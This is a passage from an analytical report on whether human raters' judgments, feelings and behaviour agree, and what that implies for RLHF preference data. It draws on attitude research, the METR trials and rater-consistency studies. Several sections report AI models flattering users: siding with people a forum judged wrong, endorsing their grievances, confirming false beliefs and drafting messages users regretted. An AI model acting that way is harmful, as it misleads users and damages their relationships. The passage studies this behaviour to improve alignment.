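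Random error could account for much of the apparent divergence, but how much depends heavily on the reliabilities of the two measures. If both reliabilities were 0.9, the corrected correlation would be only 0.42.

A corrected correlation also doesn't help a developer predict what a particular user will do, because the developer still has only the imperfect rating. Mõttus suggests that correcting for error in the outcome alone can make sense, since the aim is to predict what the person really does. Here that gives a correlation of 0.38 / √0.5, or 0.54, and the top-half guess would be right 68% of the time instead of 62%.

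Some errors make attitudes and behaviour appear to agree more than they do. Spearman's formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, but someone who reports both their attitude and their behaviour may adjust one answer to fit the other. Kraus found higher correlations in studies that relied on self-reported behaviour.

Experiments that push two components in opposite directions give better evidence of real divergence. In the colonoscopy trial, patients who were given additional discomfort remembered the procedure as less unpleasant. Careless ratings can't easily explain this difference, because they would have affected both groups of patients alike. Breckler's snake study also supports real divergence, because the lowest estimated correlation between components was only 0.38, even after allowing for random error in the individual measures.

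LaPiere's result is harder to classify. Random error is very unlikely to explain why he received 118 refusals by letter but only one in person. But the letters and visits differed in the question, the situation and often the person responding, so the gap may not be between judgment and behaviour.

### When the components agree

Glasman and Albarracín's meta-analysis covers 128 experimental conditions and 4,598 people. Attitudes predicted later behaviour better when they were easy to recall and stayed the same over time. People recalled their attitudes more easily if they had direct experience of the thing or had stated their opinion several times. Their attitudes were more stable if they were confident and had information relevant to the behaviour.

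Intentions also predict behaviour better when they are stable. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people with stable intentions and 0.27 among people with unstable ones. They also report that attitudes predict behaviour better when people consider the subject important, and when their feelings and beliefs about it agree.

Researchers can measure beforehand how confident people are in an attitude, how important it is to them and how much experience they have with its subject, so a developer could use these measures to judge when one signal might stand in for another. A programmer who has used the same coding assistant every day for a year meets most of the conditions for this, while a rater who reads one answer to a stranger's question about back pain and never learns what happened meets very few. Concluding only that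 strong attitudes guide behaviour would be circular, because many psychologists count guiding behaviour as part of what makes an attitude strong.

Judgment, feeling and behaviour can agree even when the judgment is wrong. Glasman and Albarracín found that attitudes also predicted behaviour better when people had heard only one side of an issue. If a chatbot recommended a week in bed without mentioning the drawbacks, the user might well approve of the advice, feel relieved and follow it.

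## How far ratings, feelings and outcomes diverge among people who use AI

Researchers who study AI use can sometimes measure outcomes as well as what people said, felt and did. Few studies, if any, measure all four in the same people, and most measure two. Some apparent conflicts between judgment and behaviour are disagreements between different people, or between answers to different questions.

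### Estimated speed and measured speed

Researchers can compare judgment with outcome unusually clearly in programming, because they can time the work. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to work through 246 tasks from their own projects, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers estimated afterwards that AI had cut their completion time by 20% on average, but it had increased it by 19%, according to METR's results as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

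The developers estimated time, so the trial compared a judgment with an outcome and didn't record how they felt. They gave the estimate after finishing the work, so they weren't guessing too early. But they had no comparison, because nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without. A developer who has just spent two hours on a task with AI can't see that it would have taken an hour and forty minutes without it. The dishwasher buyer in the hindsight simulation experiments similarly never learned that a cheaper model would have been good enough.

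These figures describe tools that are now well out of date. From August 2025, METR ran a second experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut completion time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

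Lower pay may also have discouraged people from taking part, since METR had cut its rate from $150 an hour to $50. Still, these developers seem to have preferred AI in both feeling and behaviour. Their preference doesn't show how much time AI saved them, and it made the saving harder to measure, because the tasks they most wanted AI for never entered the experiment.

People's own estimates have grown much larger. METR (2026) found in a May 2026 survey that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Respondents also estimated that AI had raised the value of their work to 1.3 times its normal level in March 2025, when participants in the first trial were slower with AI. The survey respondents were not the same people as in the trial, and value isn't the same as speed. METR also has reservations about the size of these estimates, and its own staff gave the lowest of any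 group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier mistake.

People may still have some idea of where AI helps most, even if they misjudge how much it helps. Before METR decided which tasks developers could use AI for, the developers predicted how long each task would take with and without it. The blogger TFD (2026) estimated in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across all tasks. This result is encouraging for pairwise labels, which don't depend on people judging the size of the benefit correctly.

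### Advice that takes the user's side

In the first METR trial, people misjudged something they could have timed. Advice about a quarrel is harder to check, and people may have reasons to prefer the wrong answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on such advice with 2,405 people.

In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third, 800 participants talked with an AI model for eight turns about a real conflict from their own past. The researchers had instructed the model either to approve or to disapprove of the participant's behaviour.

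All participants then rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also rated the quality of the response and how likely they were to return with similar questions. The table shows how much approval changed their answers, in points on seven-point scales.

| Effect of approval | Imagined conflict, experiment 1 | Imagined conflict, experiment 2 | Participant's own conflict |
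|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the approving replies more. A developer who trained on quality ratings, trust or return visits would therefore favour the replies that left people less willing to apologise. Such replies are common. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 widely used models posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

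Delay can't explain these results, because participants answered all the questions straight after reading the reply or finishing the chat. But the experiments don't show judgment conflicting with behaviour. The quality rating is a judgment about the AI, while the answers about returning and repairing are statements of intention. If someone thinks an adviser is excellent and that adviser tells them they did nothing wrong, it is consistent for them to decide not to apologise.

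There is a conflict only if someone outside the dispute judges that the participants should apologise. The forum's verdict provides that judgment for the imagined disputes. Nobody outside the conversation established who was at fault in the real conflicts, and Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that they deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, so some of those participants may have been right not to apologise.

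The closest measure of behaviour was a letter that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Among those who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault in the letter, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. Writing a letter for an experiment is much easier than facing an angry relative, so the letters are probably better evidence of people's intentions than of what they would do.

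It is also unclear how much of the effect is due to flattery. The disapproving model in the live chat had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which made it much harsher than most chatbots. The experiments had no neutral version, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The comparison therefore can't show whether approval made people less willing to apologise or criticism made them more willing.

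A further result suggests that ratings may miss undue influence. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants gave higher ratings to replies they were told a person had written and trusted them more, but the supposed author did not significantly affect how far a reply changed their view of who was right.

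### Agreement that raters don't notice

Cheng's participants could at least see which side the reply was on. In emotional support, a reply can take someone's side less openly. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, distinguish three things that a supportive reply can do:

- **Soothe**, by acknowledging feelings or calming the person down
- **Reframe**, by offering another way to see the situation
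- **Endorse**, by agreeing with the person's account of what happened or of who is to blame

Suppose someone writes that a friend cancelled dinner because she doesn't care about them. The reply "That sounds really disappointing" comforts them, while "She clearly doesn't value you" endorses their explanation. Both replies are kind, and a reader could easily mistake the second for sympathy.

The researchers took 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, and had GPT-5.6 reply to each one three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other language models scored the replies. The researchers then showed 90 of the replies to 94 American adults without clinical training, each of whom saw one post and its three replies. They marked which behaviours were present in each reply and rated its helpfulness and desirability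 from 0 to 4.

| | No instructions | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing, change in standard deviations | – | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframing, change in standard deviations | – | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorsing, change in standard deviations | – | +0.21 | −0.10 |
| Average helpfulness rating | 2.73 | 2.87 | 2.78 |
| Average desirability rating | 2.77 | 2.93 | 2.67 |

The friend endorsed more and reframed less than the therapist, yet raters found them about equally helpful. This may be partly because raters missed some of the endorsement. Two clinically trained annotators independently coded 60 of the replies. Where both agreed that a type of endorsement was present, a majority of lay raters marked it in only 18 of 30 cases (60%), compared with 86% for soothing.

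This comparison covers two groups' judgments of the same finished replies, so it doesn't measure behaviour, outcomes or the effect of delay. The groups differed in training, and the raters assessed whether a reply was helpful while the coders assessed whether it agreed with the writer. A rater could notice the agreement and think it was deserved. Chi and colleagues accept that endorsement is sometimes appropriate, as when someone has been treated unfairly.

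A less troubling reading is also possible. The friend and therapist replies differed in endorsement by only about 0.3 standard deviations, so we wouldn't expect a large gap in helpfulness even if raters had noticed the difference and disliked it. The trained annotators themselves didn't agree very well about endorsement (kappa = 0.40). The raters were also judging replies to strangers, although the paper's title refers to users. Someone in distress might be better or worse than these raters at recognising unhelpful agreement.

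The study's practical lesson is still fairly secure. A general question about helpfulness is unlikely to reveal whether a model endorses too much. To find out, a developer would have to ask about endorsement directly, and preferably ask people with some training.

### Thumbs up for conversations that may do harm

To see how real users react, Anthropic can look at the thumbs up and thumbs down that people give Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, compared these reactions with an assessment of whether each conversation might disempower the user. They define disempowerment by whether people see the world accurately and act on their own values, and they look for three kinds of distortion:

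- **Reality distortion**: the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, as when Claude confirms that the user is the target of a government plot.
- **Value judgment distortion**: the user hands moral judgments over to Claude, for example by asking it to decide whether they are a good person.
- **Action distortion**: the user hands over decisions or actions that ought to express their own values, such as what to write to a partner during a break-up.

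The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to remove conversations where the issue hardly arises, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. When the rating was moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, which the researchers call "actualized" disempowerment. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of the human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, and the classifier could easily rate a conversation as moderate when a person would call it mild.

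An analysis of 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 found that severe cases of distortion were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 conversation in 1,300 for distortion of reality, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Milder potential for distortion was far more common, and the risk was concentrated in subjects such as relationships and health.

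The approval figures come from a separate sample of 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these ratings, 79.8% were thumbs up. The rate was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, for all three kinds of distortion. Sharma and colleagues chart the individual rates without printing the figures, but because the baseline is about 80%, the difference can't be more than about 20 percentage points.

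Timing may explain some of the higher approval rate for potentially disempowering conversations. The share of thumbs up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and these conversations also became more common over that period. But even if all of them had taken place between June and October 2025, this would raise their approval rate by only about 3 points. The same pattern also appeared in every subject area, so it isn't just that people rate conversations about relationships more generously.

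This first result compares users' quick reactions with an AI model's assessment of the risk, so it doesn't show that the users came to harm. Users may sometimes approve because they want to hand over a decision, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their findings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

The second result comes closer to an outcome. Approval fell well below the baseline when a conversation contained signs of actualised value judgment or action distortion. The researchers describe a group of about 50 cases in which users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached to romantic interests, relatives or former partners. Many regretted it immediately, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some had lost the relationship they were trying to save.

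Timing is a plausible explanation for this reversal, since these users had learned what happened after they sent their messages. But the method also produces part of it, because the classifier often identifies these cases by expressions of regret, and someone who has just told Claude "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to give it a thumbs up. The comparison would be fairer if researchers identified everyone who had sent a drafted message, including those who were glad they had.

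By contrast, approval stayed above the baseline in cases of actualised reality distortion. These users had adopted false beliefs, such as elaborate conspiracy theories, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most still held those beliefs. This complicates the idea that ratings become more reliable once people have seen the consequences. A customer who buys the wrong television finds out when it arrives, but someone who thinks their family is conspiring against them may take a family row as further proof.

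The study can also detect regret only if the user returns to the same conversation and expresses it. It would miss someone who sends a message Claude drafted, loses a friend over it and never tells Claude. The researchers therefore think they probably underestimate the rates of actualised disempowerment, which they put at 0.048% of conversations for reality distortion and 0.018% for action distortion.

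### What a reward model made of the same choice

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model scores such conversations highly, as users appear to. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited a disempowering reply and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each. They then used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to select the highest-scoring reply from varying numbers of these. If the model gave disempowering replies higher scores, the selected replies should have been disempowering more often as the number of candidates grew.

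The reward model made them neither much more nor much less common. This is a milder result than we might expect from the thumbs-up data, but the conversations were artificial, and the classifier sometimes labelled replies differently despite no apparent difference between them.

In one example, a user has a report due and hasn't eaten by one in the afternoon. They say they can't think straight and ask the AI to "just decide for me". One reply tells them to stop, eat something and then work for 45 minutes. The other recommends much the same but adds that they know their own situation best, and asks which option sounds more doable. The reward model scored the first reply 0.838 and the second −0.139. If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the predicted chance that a person would prefer the first reply is about 73%.

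The classifier counted the first reply as disempowering, but many people would agree with the reward model's score. The user asked for a decision about lunch, and handing the question back doesn't obviously respect their values more. So approval isn't always mistaken when it conflicts with the classifier's label.

### Following advice and feeling better

To find out whether advice helps, researchers have to return to people later. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that did this, led by the UK AI Security Institute with a representative British sample of 2,302 people. Those who received advice spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, participants reported their well-being and whether they intended to follow the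 advice straight after the conversation, then reported their well-being again two weeks later and said whether they had followed the advice.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 75% of those who received advice said they had followed it. The figure was 60% for serious personal problems and high-stakes recommendations. But the conversations had no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with casual ones.

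This trial compared what people said they did with how they said they felt. The chatbot would have looked very successful to a developer who treated following its advice as a sign of the advice's quality. But people may follow advice because it is easy, or because they already planned to do the same thing. Some may also have said they followed it when they hadn't, since nobody checked.

Timing could explain some of this gap. Two weeks is too short for many changes to help, and the person with the sore back would have ten weeks of exercises left. A question about general well-being may also miss an improvement in one part of someone's life. The trial gives us good reason not to equate following advice with benefiting from it, but it doesn't show that the advice was bad.

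Repeated use can change ratings even when there is no outcome to learn about. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. Some used a version that remembered earlier conversations, some used one with information about them from a survey, and the rest used one with no personal information. How useful and competent people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, depended more on how long they had been using it than on which version they used.

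However, personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information. A developer could have missed that difference by comparing the three versions only on ratings of usefulness or closeness. They might also have mistaken familiarity for an improvement in the chatbot if they compared one version's first-day rating with another's fifth-day rating.

People's behaviour does sometimes depend on the quality of what they read. Akbulut and colleagues describe an experiment by Landes and colleagues that varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. Few people adopted the advice when the justification was bad, but those participants could see that the reasoning was poor. People also don't always lower their ratings once they know the outcome, and they didn't for the chatbot trained with hindsight simulation.

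## Whether raters' verbal judgments report preferences they hold

A rater who marks answer A as better on Monday and answer B as better on Thursday may not have a settled judgment, so it makes little sense to ask whether their feelings or behaviour match it.

Political scientists met this problem long before RLHF. In 1964 Philip Converse reported on a survey that had asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times, about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. You would get 13 if 6 of the 20 had firm opinions and the other 14 guessed, because 7 of the 14 would match by luck. Converse concluded that many people had no opinion and answered anyway, and researchers now call such answers non-attitudes.

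Answers can also change because people change their minds, but then they should drift further from the original as time passes. Converse found that people's first answers predicted their third answers just as accurately as their second. On one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing, the results almost exactly fitted a model in which some people never change their answer and everyone else answers at random. Other questions fitted it less well. Vague questions could also produce unstable answers, but Converse found that people who had raised a subject unprompted gave much steadier answers than others to the same questions.

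In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic described another way an answer can fail to report an existing preference. People may care about the relevant things but have no ranking of the options, so they construct one when asked. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) summarises the evidence. For example, people favour a medical treatment more if they read its survival rate than if they read its death rate, and their preferences can depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them.

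Non-attitudes and constructed preferences would affect a reward model differently. Suppose 100 raters compare the two answers about back pain. Fifty have a view, and 73% of them prefer A. Their choices alone would give a score gap of 1. The other fifty have no view and split evenly, so about 61 or 62 of the 100 raters pick A. The non-attitudes reduce the gap to 0.47, but A still scores higher.

If raters construct their preferences when asked, the wording of the question can change which answer wins. Raters may think of the exercises and choose A when asked "Which answer is more useful?", but think of B's sympathy and choose B when asked "Which answer would you rather receive?" Each question could produce a clear majority that another group of raters would reproduce.

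### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether raters hold preferences before working out how to combine them. They distinguish four types of response:

- **Non-attitude**: the rater has no preference and answers because the task requires it. Developers should leave these responses out or give them less weight.
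- **Constructed preference**: the rater forms a view from whatever stands out at the time. Developers should improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously.
- **Measurement artifact**: the rater misreads the answer or misunderstands the task. Developers should fix the task or screen the raters.
- **Genuine preference**: the rater has a real attitude, though it may not be fully formed. Developers can train on it.

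To tell which judgments report preferences that raters hold, the researchers propose four tests of consistency. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the two answers, or compare a rater's responses to different items that involve the same value. None of these tests would reveal that one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, because both raters may answer consistently.

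Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. One of them, PRISM, contains people's scores for chatbot replies. Among 683 pairs of very similar exchanges that the same person had scored, 136 had scores that differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In about half of those pairs the two replies were not identical, so some of the differences in score may have been reasonable. The researchers therefore examined 44 pairs in which the prompt, the reply and the model were the same.

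They classified 25 of the 44 (57%) as non-attitudes. In one of these, a person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another 14 were constructed preferences. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive, received scores of 87 and 54. Four were artifacts, including scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt. They counted only one as a genuine preference that was still forming.

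The 57% covers only cases the researchers had already selected for being inconsistent, so it doesn't show that most ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depended on their view of what people could plausibly have a preference about, and they classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. Some of these ratings may be inconsistent for another reason: a greeting can be faultless but almost useless, and a scale from bad to good doesn't specify which matters. The person who gave the same greeting 10 and 100 might still choose it over a rude one every time.

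In PluriHarms, the other dataset, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were. The researchers identified three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent but that were worded differently. A person's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other version of it.

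Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by about 13 points out of 100. Both effects seem smaller in the detailed results. The 13 points are the difference between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by about half as much. In simulations with five raters per prompt, 17 labels flipped when the researchers used only consistent raters, and 11 flipped when they used only inconsistent ones. If the 18.6% combines these counts, removing inconsistent raters flipped about 11% of labels.

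In this analysis, "inconsistent" also has a different meaning, which is that a rater's scores vary a lot among prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, compared with random sets of prompts that the same person rated. Suppose one rater scores five prompts on a theme 90, 90, 95, 95 and 90, and a second scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The second rater could easily count as less consistent, but may be separating mild requests from serious ones. This might also explain why the "consistent" raters gave higher harm ratings. The result shows that the choice of raters affects the labels, but it doesn't show that the excluded raters had no preferences.

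### No preference or a weak one

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tests stability more directly, using pairwise choices. Participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so they had more reason to care than someone rating answers to a stranger's prompt. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had originally called it "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

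Two quite different explanations fit the 68%, if we ignore the fact that people could also call the answers about the same:

- Everyone has a weak preference and picks their favourite 80% of the time. The chance of the same choice twice is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.
- People have a firm preference in 36% of comparisons and toss a coin in the other 64%. The chance is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68.

A third round wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, since under both, raters would make the same choice all three times in 52% of comparisons. Over ten rounds, they would make the same choice every time in 11% of comparisons under the first explanation and 36% under the second, but by then they would probably remember their answers.

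The distinction matters because developers can learn from a weak preference but not from a choice made with no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone picks A in 75% of contexts, a developer can defensibly train on that. They also concede that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical in the data, and that they inferred the difference from the content. They had only seven pairs of prompts in PluriHarms, and one researcher decided how the prompts in each pair should compare. They leave open how common the problem is and whether filtering would improve reward models.

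Developers can ask raters how strong a preference is without settling whether their judgments report preferences they already hold. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that strong preferences were more stable, and the difference was large enough that its researchers used only the "much better" comparisons to test their model. The study had ten participants, too few to establish how much more stable strong preferences are. Anthropic's early RLHF researchers discarded information about the strength of preferences when they reduced an eight-point score to a plain choice.

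### Explaining a choice they didn't make

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when their choice is misreported to them moments later. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI replies. After half of the choices, a page showed them a reply, presented it as the one they had picked, and asked them to explain why it was better. Four times per person, it was actually the reply they had rejected.

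Participants failed to point out 91% of the 200 swaps. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiments, people chose between photographs of faces and failed to report 87% of swaps at the time. Wu had language models sort the explanations by what they described, then checked the results by hand:

| What the participant wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Reasons that matched the reply they had chosen | 34.5% |
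| Reasons that matched the reply on the page | 21% |
| General praise that could apply to either | 35.5% |
| An objection that this was not their choice | 9% |

One participant praised the detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which appeared in the reply they had chosen but not in the one swapped in for it. Explanations like this were more common than ones that matched the swapped-in reply. Wu suggests that these people remembered something about their choice without consciously noticing the swap. They may also have started writing from memory without reading the page carefully. Either way, they seem to have had reasons for their original choice and kept them.

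Some participants may also have noticed the swap and said nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) found that people's pupils widened when they saw a swapped picture, whether or not they reported the swap, and concluded that people often notice swaps but hesitate to mention them. Wu cites this evidence but argues that it makes no difference to training, because rating platforms record labels and not pupil size, so a rater who notices a swap and stays silent leaves the same record as one who noticed nothing. Wu is right about the record, but the evidence still matters to whether raters hold preferences, since someone who notices the swap knows what they chose.

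The 91% figure does not measure how many labels are wrong, because participants had already made their choices when Wu swapped the replies, and ordinary RLHF involves no such swap. The experiment is more worrying for written critiques, since a fifth of the explanations gave reasons for preferring a reply the person had just rejected.

Participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, not far above chance. This shows that people chose differently from one another, but each of them might make the same choices if asked again.

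### What wrong labels do to a reward model

To find out how much unreliable labels matter, Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons from Anthropic with some of the labels reversed. Wu then used comparisons held back from training to measure the reward margin (the average score gap between the chosen and rejected answers) and accuracy (how often the model scores the chosen answer higher).

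Reversing about 16% of labels halved the margin for DeBERTa, a model with 86 million parameters. For Gemma, a model with 2 billion, it took about 33%. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30%.

The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain this. Suppose 95% of raters prefer A, which gives a score gap of about 3. If we reverse 16% of the labels at random, about 81% appear to prefer A, and the gap falls to about 1.4. The model is much less confident but still ranks A first, so a measure that only counts correct rankings shows no change.

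A smaller margin would be harmless if it only changed the scale of the scores. To check whether it did more, Wu had a chatbot write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used the reward models to choose the best answer to each, and evaluated the choices with a model trained on the original labels. The choices got worse as more training labels were reversed, and with 50% reversed they were no better than random. Yet the models trained on partly reversed labels gave their own choices higher scores as they had more answers to pick from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would think the process was working.

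Reversing the 30% of comparisons with the smallest margins did far more damage than reversing the 30% with the largest. Wu considers this especially worrying because preferences are least stable when the options are close. But Wu reversed all the labels on those comparisons, which trains the model consistently in the wrong direction. Raters with no preference would get only about half of them wrong, and their errors would partly cancel out.

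Both models were small compared with those companies use. The original labels already contained mistakes, so Wu's percentages show how much additional error these models could tolerate, rather than the total error a dataset can contain.

### Training raters to prefer in a chosen way

If the way developers ask affects raters' answers, developers can also deliberately use it to shape those answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simple game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. All participants learned these values, then compared short clips of two routes.

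Raters can sensibly compare the clips in at least two ways. They can add up the points scored in each, or judge how close the driver's decisions came to the best possible ones. A clip in which the vehicle collects a coin while driving away from its destination may score more points than another even though the driver's decisions were worse. An algorithm designed for raters who use one method will learn the wrong values if they use the other.

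The researchers tried three ways of getting people to rate clips by a particular method, either adding up points or judging decisions. Displaying the relevant score beside each clip worked for both methods, with about 40 people per group. Training people to calculate the score also worked for both, with ten people per group. When people trained on one game and then rated another, the training still worked for adding up points but not for judging decisions, perhaps because calculating the score for decisions was tiring.

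The simplest approach, tested with nine people per group, was to change the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices significantly towards the points method. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had a smaller effect that could have been chance. In a version of the game with random events, a question designed to encourage a third method instead shifted choices significantly towards judging decisions.

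The researchers had fixed what everything was worth, so they argue that they changed how people expressed their preferences, not what those people valued. Developers do something similar when they give raters guidelines. But more uniform answers aren't always more useful. When people were trained to add up points, their choices fit the assumed method better, yet the algorithm learned worse values from those choices than from the choices of untrained people.

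These studies show that a rater can give orderly, predictable answers because of recent instruction. A consistency test alone would not reveal that the instruction was the cause. Because the studies were small and used routes on a grid, they don't show how much the same training would change people's judgments of chatbot answers.

### Which ratings hold up

A developer could accept all this and still argue that most ratings are usable because averaging cancels out errors, guidelines define what to look for, and many comparisons are easy.

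Averaging across raters can produce very reliable scores. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, had people compare chatbot answers that contained an advertisement in one of four positions. When the researchers repeatedly split the data into random halves, overall preferences for each position matched almost perfectly between the two halves, with a reliability of 0.975 for labelled advertisements and 0.966 for unlabelled ones (1 is perfect). The task was narrow, with only four positions to score, and the researchers measured the stability of the average, not of each rater.

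But averaging removes only errors that point in different directions. In PluriHarms, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart to two versions of a question about finding security flaws in an app, and 24% did so for the reactor requests. The average scores for the security questions differed by only 1 point, because the individual differences cancelled out. The averages for the reactor requests differed by 15 points, and adding more raters would not remove a difference like that. (Some people might say that the requests really did differ in harmfulness.)

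Clear criteria help most when raters understand a word such as "helpful" differently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers collect labels to teach a model standards. If they are right, clear criteria also make it less important whether raters have preferences of their own, and developers need to test whether raters applied the standard correctly.

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Such cases include many comparisons in which one answer contains an obvious mistake or ignores the request. They don't include much of what developers now want from preference data, such as subtle differences in style, or questions about political neutrality, emotional support and borderline harm. For those, a single label is weak evidence of what the rater prefers. A developer would do better to repeat some comparisons, vary the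 wording and let raters say that they have no preference.

Feelings and behaviour might not be more stable. Converse found that people's loyalty to a political party was much steadier than their views on policy, but people know their party for years, while a rater has usually only just read the answer. Kanwal and Tran point out that hunger and arousal change what people want from one moment to the next. If a rater finds a joke funny on Monday and tiresome on Thursday, both reactions are real, but neither reliably predicts the next one.

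When asked a question, people may give an opinion they don't hold out of politeness. Unprompted behaviour avoids this cause of non-attitudes, but it can still change with the situation, for example if a redesign makes the copy button more prominent. To compare how stable judgments, feelings and behaviour are, a developer could show people the same answers several days apart and record their choices, reactions and edits both times.

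## How raters' affect could be measured and how accurate the measures are

Ideally, a measure of affect would show when a rater who marked answer A as better felt slightly bored by it and slightly comforted by answer B. These feelings are harder to detect than terror or delight because they are mild and the rater is reading silently. The measure should also separate valence (how pleasant a feeling is) from arousal (how activated the person is), because a sensor that detects only arousal can't distinguish irritation from joy.

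### Asking people how they feel

The simplest method is to ask raters how they feel. A rater marks one number from 1 to 9 for how pleasant they feel (valence) and another for how excited they feel (arousal). Some questionnaires instead use cartoon figures, which range from frowning to smiling for valence and from sleepy to wide-eyed for arousal. The developer then treats the answers as a measure of the rater's feelings.

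The accuracy of such reports is hard to judge because there is no better measure to check them against. Researchers can at least check whether different groups' reports agree. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) showed people 2,185 short videos of things such as births, accidents and practical jokes. Some participants, mostly in North America and Europe, answered in English, and others answered in Japanese. After adjusting for disagreement within each group, the researchers found that the two groups' valence ratings correlated at 0.74, but their arousal ratings at about zero. For specific emotions such as amusement, fear and sadness, the correlation was above 0.9.

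The videos may have excited the two groups differently, or the question about arousal may have meant something different in Japanese. Only 118 people rated valence and arousal, so this comparison is less certain than the one for specific emotions. Still, a developer with raters in several countries might do better to ask them how amused or annoyed they are than how excited they are.

Timing is a problem too. Asking after every paragraph interrupts the reading, while asking at the end relies on memory, and the colonoscopy patients' memories of their discomfort depended little on how long it had lasted. A rater who has just marked A as better may also say they enjoyed it to seem consistent, so it makes sense to ask about the feeling before the choice.

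### Reading faces

Software can use a camera to detect facial movements, such as raised lip corners or lowered brows, and then infer an emotion from them. The inference is much less certain than the detection.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews evidence on how often people make the expected face when they feel anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise, and how often they make it when they don't. It cites a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. The intensity of the expected expression had an average correlation of 0.32 with measures of the emotion, and people made the expected face in about 19% of emotional episodes. Most studies don't report how often people made the expected face without the emotion.

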